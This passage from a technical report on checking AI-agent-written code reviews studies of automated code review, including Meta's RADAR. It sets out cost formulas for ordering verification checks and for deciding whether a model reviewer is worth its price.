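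Figures from everyday use mostly describe comments and merges. *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* (Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues, 2026) compared pull requests in public projects with agent-written code by who had commented on them. Projects merged 45.2% of the 281 pull requests with comments only from review agents, and 68.4% of the 1,176 with comments only from humans. Among 98 abandoned pull requests with only automated comments, 60.2% had reviews in which less than about a third of the comments raised a substantial issue.

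The study contrasts this with a vendor's report that 80% of pull requests needed no human comments when automated review was on. But the merge rates don't show that automated review causes people to abandon work. Maintainers may not comment on changes that don't interest them. The researchers also identified substantial comments partly by keywords, which can miss useful ones.

Developers at the company Beko resolved 73.8% of automated review comments, according to an earlier study cited in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026). The paper warns that this isn't a repair rate, since a developer can close a comment without fixing anything.

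Verification also takes reviewers' time. In a survey of 2,590 people, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that those who used AI for review reported slightly more difficulty with review volume than those who didn't. The tools didn't necessarily cause this difficulty, since people with more to review may be more likely to use AI, but the result doesn't suggest that the tools have solved the problem.

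Meta reports better results for its own system, RADAR, in *Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (2026). RADAR merges changes automatically if they pass a series of checks. Meta says that the median review took 35% less time than it did for changes reviewed by people, and that the median time to close fell by "over 330%". The second figure can't be literally true, because a time can't fall by more than 100%. RADAR also accepts only low-risk changes, which would probably have been quicker to review anyway.

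### The order of checks

A check of the folder and commit takes well under a second, and a failure there makes every later result irrelevant. It should therefore come first. For checks that don't depend on each other, a simple calculation gives the cheapest order. Let check 1 cost c₁ and fail a share q₁ of the work, and check 2 cost c₂ and fail a share q₂, with failures independent. If the verifier stops at the first failure, running check 1 first costs c₁ + (1 − q₁)c₂ on average. This is cheaper than the reverse order when:

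c₁ ÷ q₁ < c₂ ÷ q₂

A cheap check that often fails should run before an expensive one that rarely does. For most coding tasks, this suggests an order like the following:

| Check | What to do if it fails |
|---|---|
| Folder, repository, branch and commit | Stop, because later results would be about the wrong files |
| Changed files against the limits in the request | Block the work |
| Build in a clean checkout | Stop and return the error to the generator |
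| Tests, stored state and page layout | Run them all, then return the failures together |
| A model's review of the remaining criteria | Return reproducible failures, and send unclear ones to a person |

Stopping at the first failure saves computing time but can waste repair cycles. If the verifier in the CSV example stopped at the billing edit, the generator would fix that and then need a second cycle to fix the filter. It is usually better to stop only when a failure makes the later checks meaningless.

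RADAR follows a similar order. It first sorts changes by author and source, then applies eligibility rules and deterministic code checks. A risk score and a model's review come next, and deterministic checks run again before the change is merged. Repeating them makes sense because other people's changes may have reached the main branch in the meantime.

A failure should block the work automatically when the rule comes directly from the request and the check is reliable, as with the edited billing file. A failure should go to a person when it depends on an interpretation, when the verifier couldn't tell whether a criterion was met, or when the generator and verifier still disagree after a couple of repairs. A person should also review rejections by an agent-written verifier that has never accepted valid work.

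Some accepted work also needs human review. Yang and colleagues conclude that fully automatic review is suitable only for narrow changes with minor consequences. Agents were worse at finding bugs in large or mixed changes. Human reviewers were relatively better at finding problems that make code hard to maintain, while agents were better at finding severe bugs.

### The cost of a check and of a missed fault

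A check is worth running if the faults it catches would cost more than the check and its false rejections. Let q be the share of faulty work, d the share of faults that the check catches and L the cost of a missed fault. Let c be the cost of the check, f its false-rejection rate and W the cost of dealing with a false rejection. The check pays for itself when:

q·d·L > c + (1 − q)·f·W

In the Django reviews by Opus 5.5 at medium effort, 16.7% of the patches were wrong. The reviewer caught 53% of the wrong patches, rejected 5.7% of the correct ones and cost $0.095 per patch. If each false rejection takes $20 worth of a developer's time, the review pays for itself when a missed wrong patch costs more than about $12. If false rejections cost nothing, that threshold would be about $1.08. Most of the expense is therefore the developer's time, and a cheaper model that rejects more correct patches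 could easily cost more overall.

The same reasoning applies to extra effort. In that study, moving Opus from low to medium effort cost $0.41 for each additional wrong patch caught, and moving from medium to high cost $2.30. But 61% of the patches in the sample were wrong. If only 16.7% were wrong, the costs would rise to about $1.51 and $8.43, though the $8.43 figure is very uncertain because it depends on a single extra patch. A second reviewer would also catch fewer new faults than its own catch rate suggests, because it would miss some of the same faults as the first.

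For the CSV export, comparing the list of changed files takes almost no time or money and could prevent an error in customers' invoices, so it should run every time. Opening the page at phone width takes a few seconds and is worth it if customers or staff use phones. A model's opinion on whether the button matches its neighbours costs a few cents and takes time to read, and the shop could reasonably do without it. A full arrangement like Anthropic's, which cost over 20 times as much as a single agent, would be hard to justify for one button.
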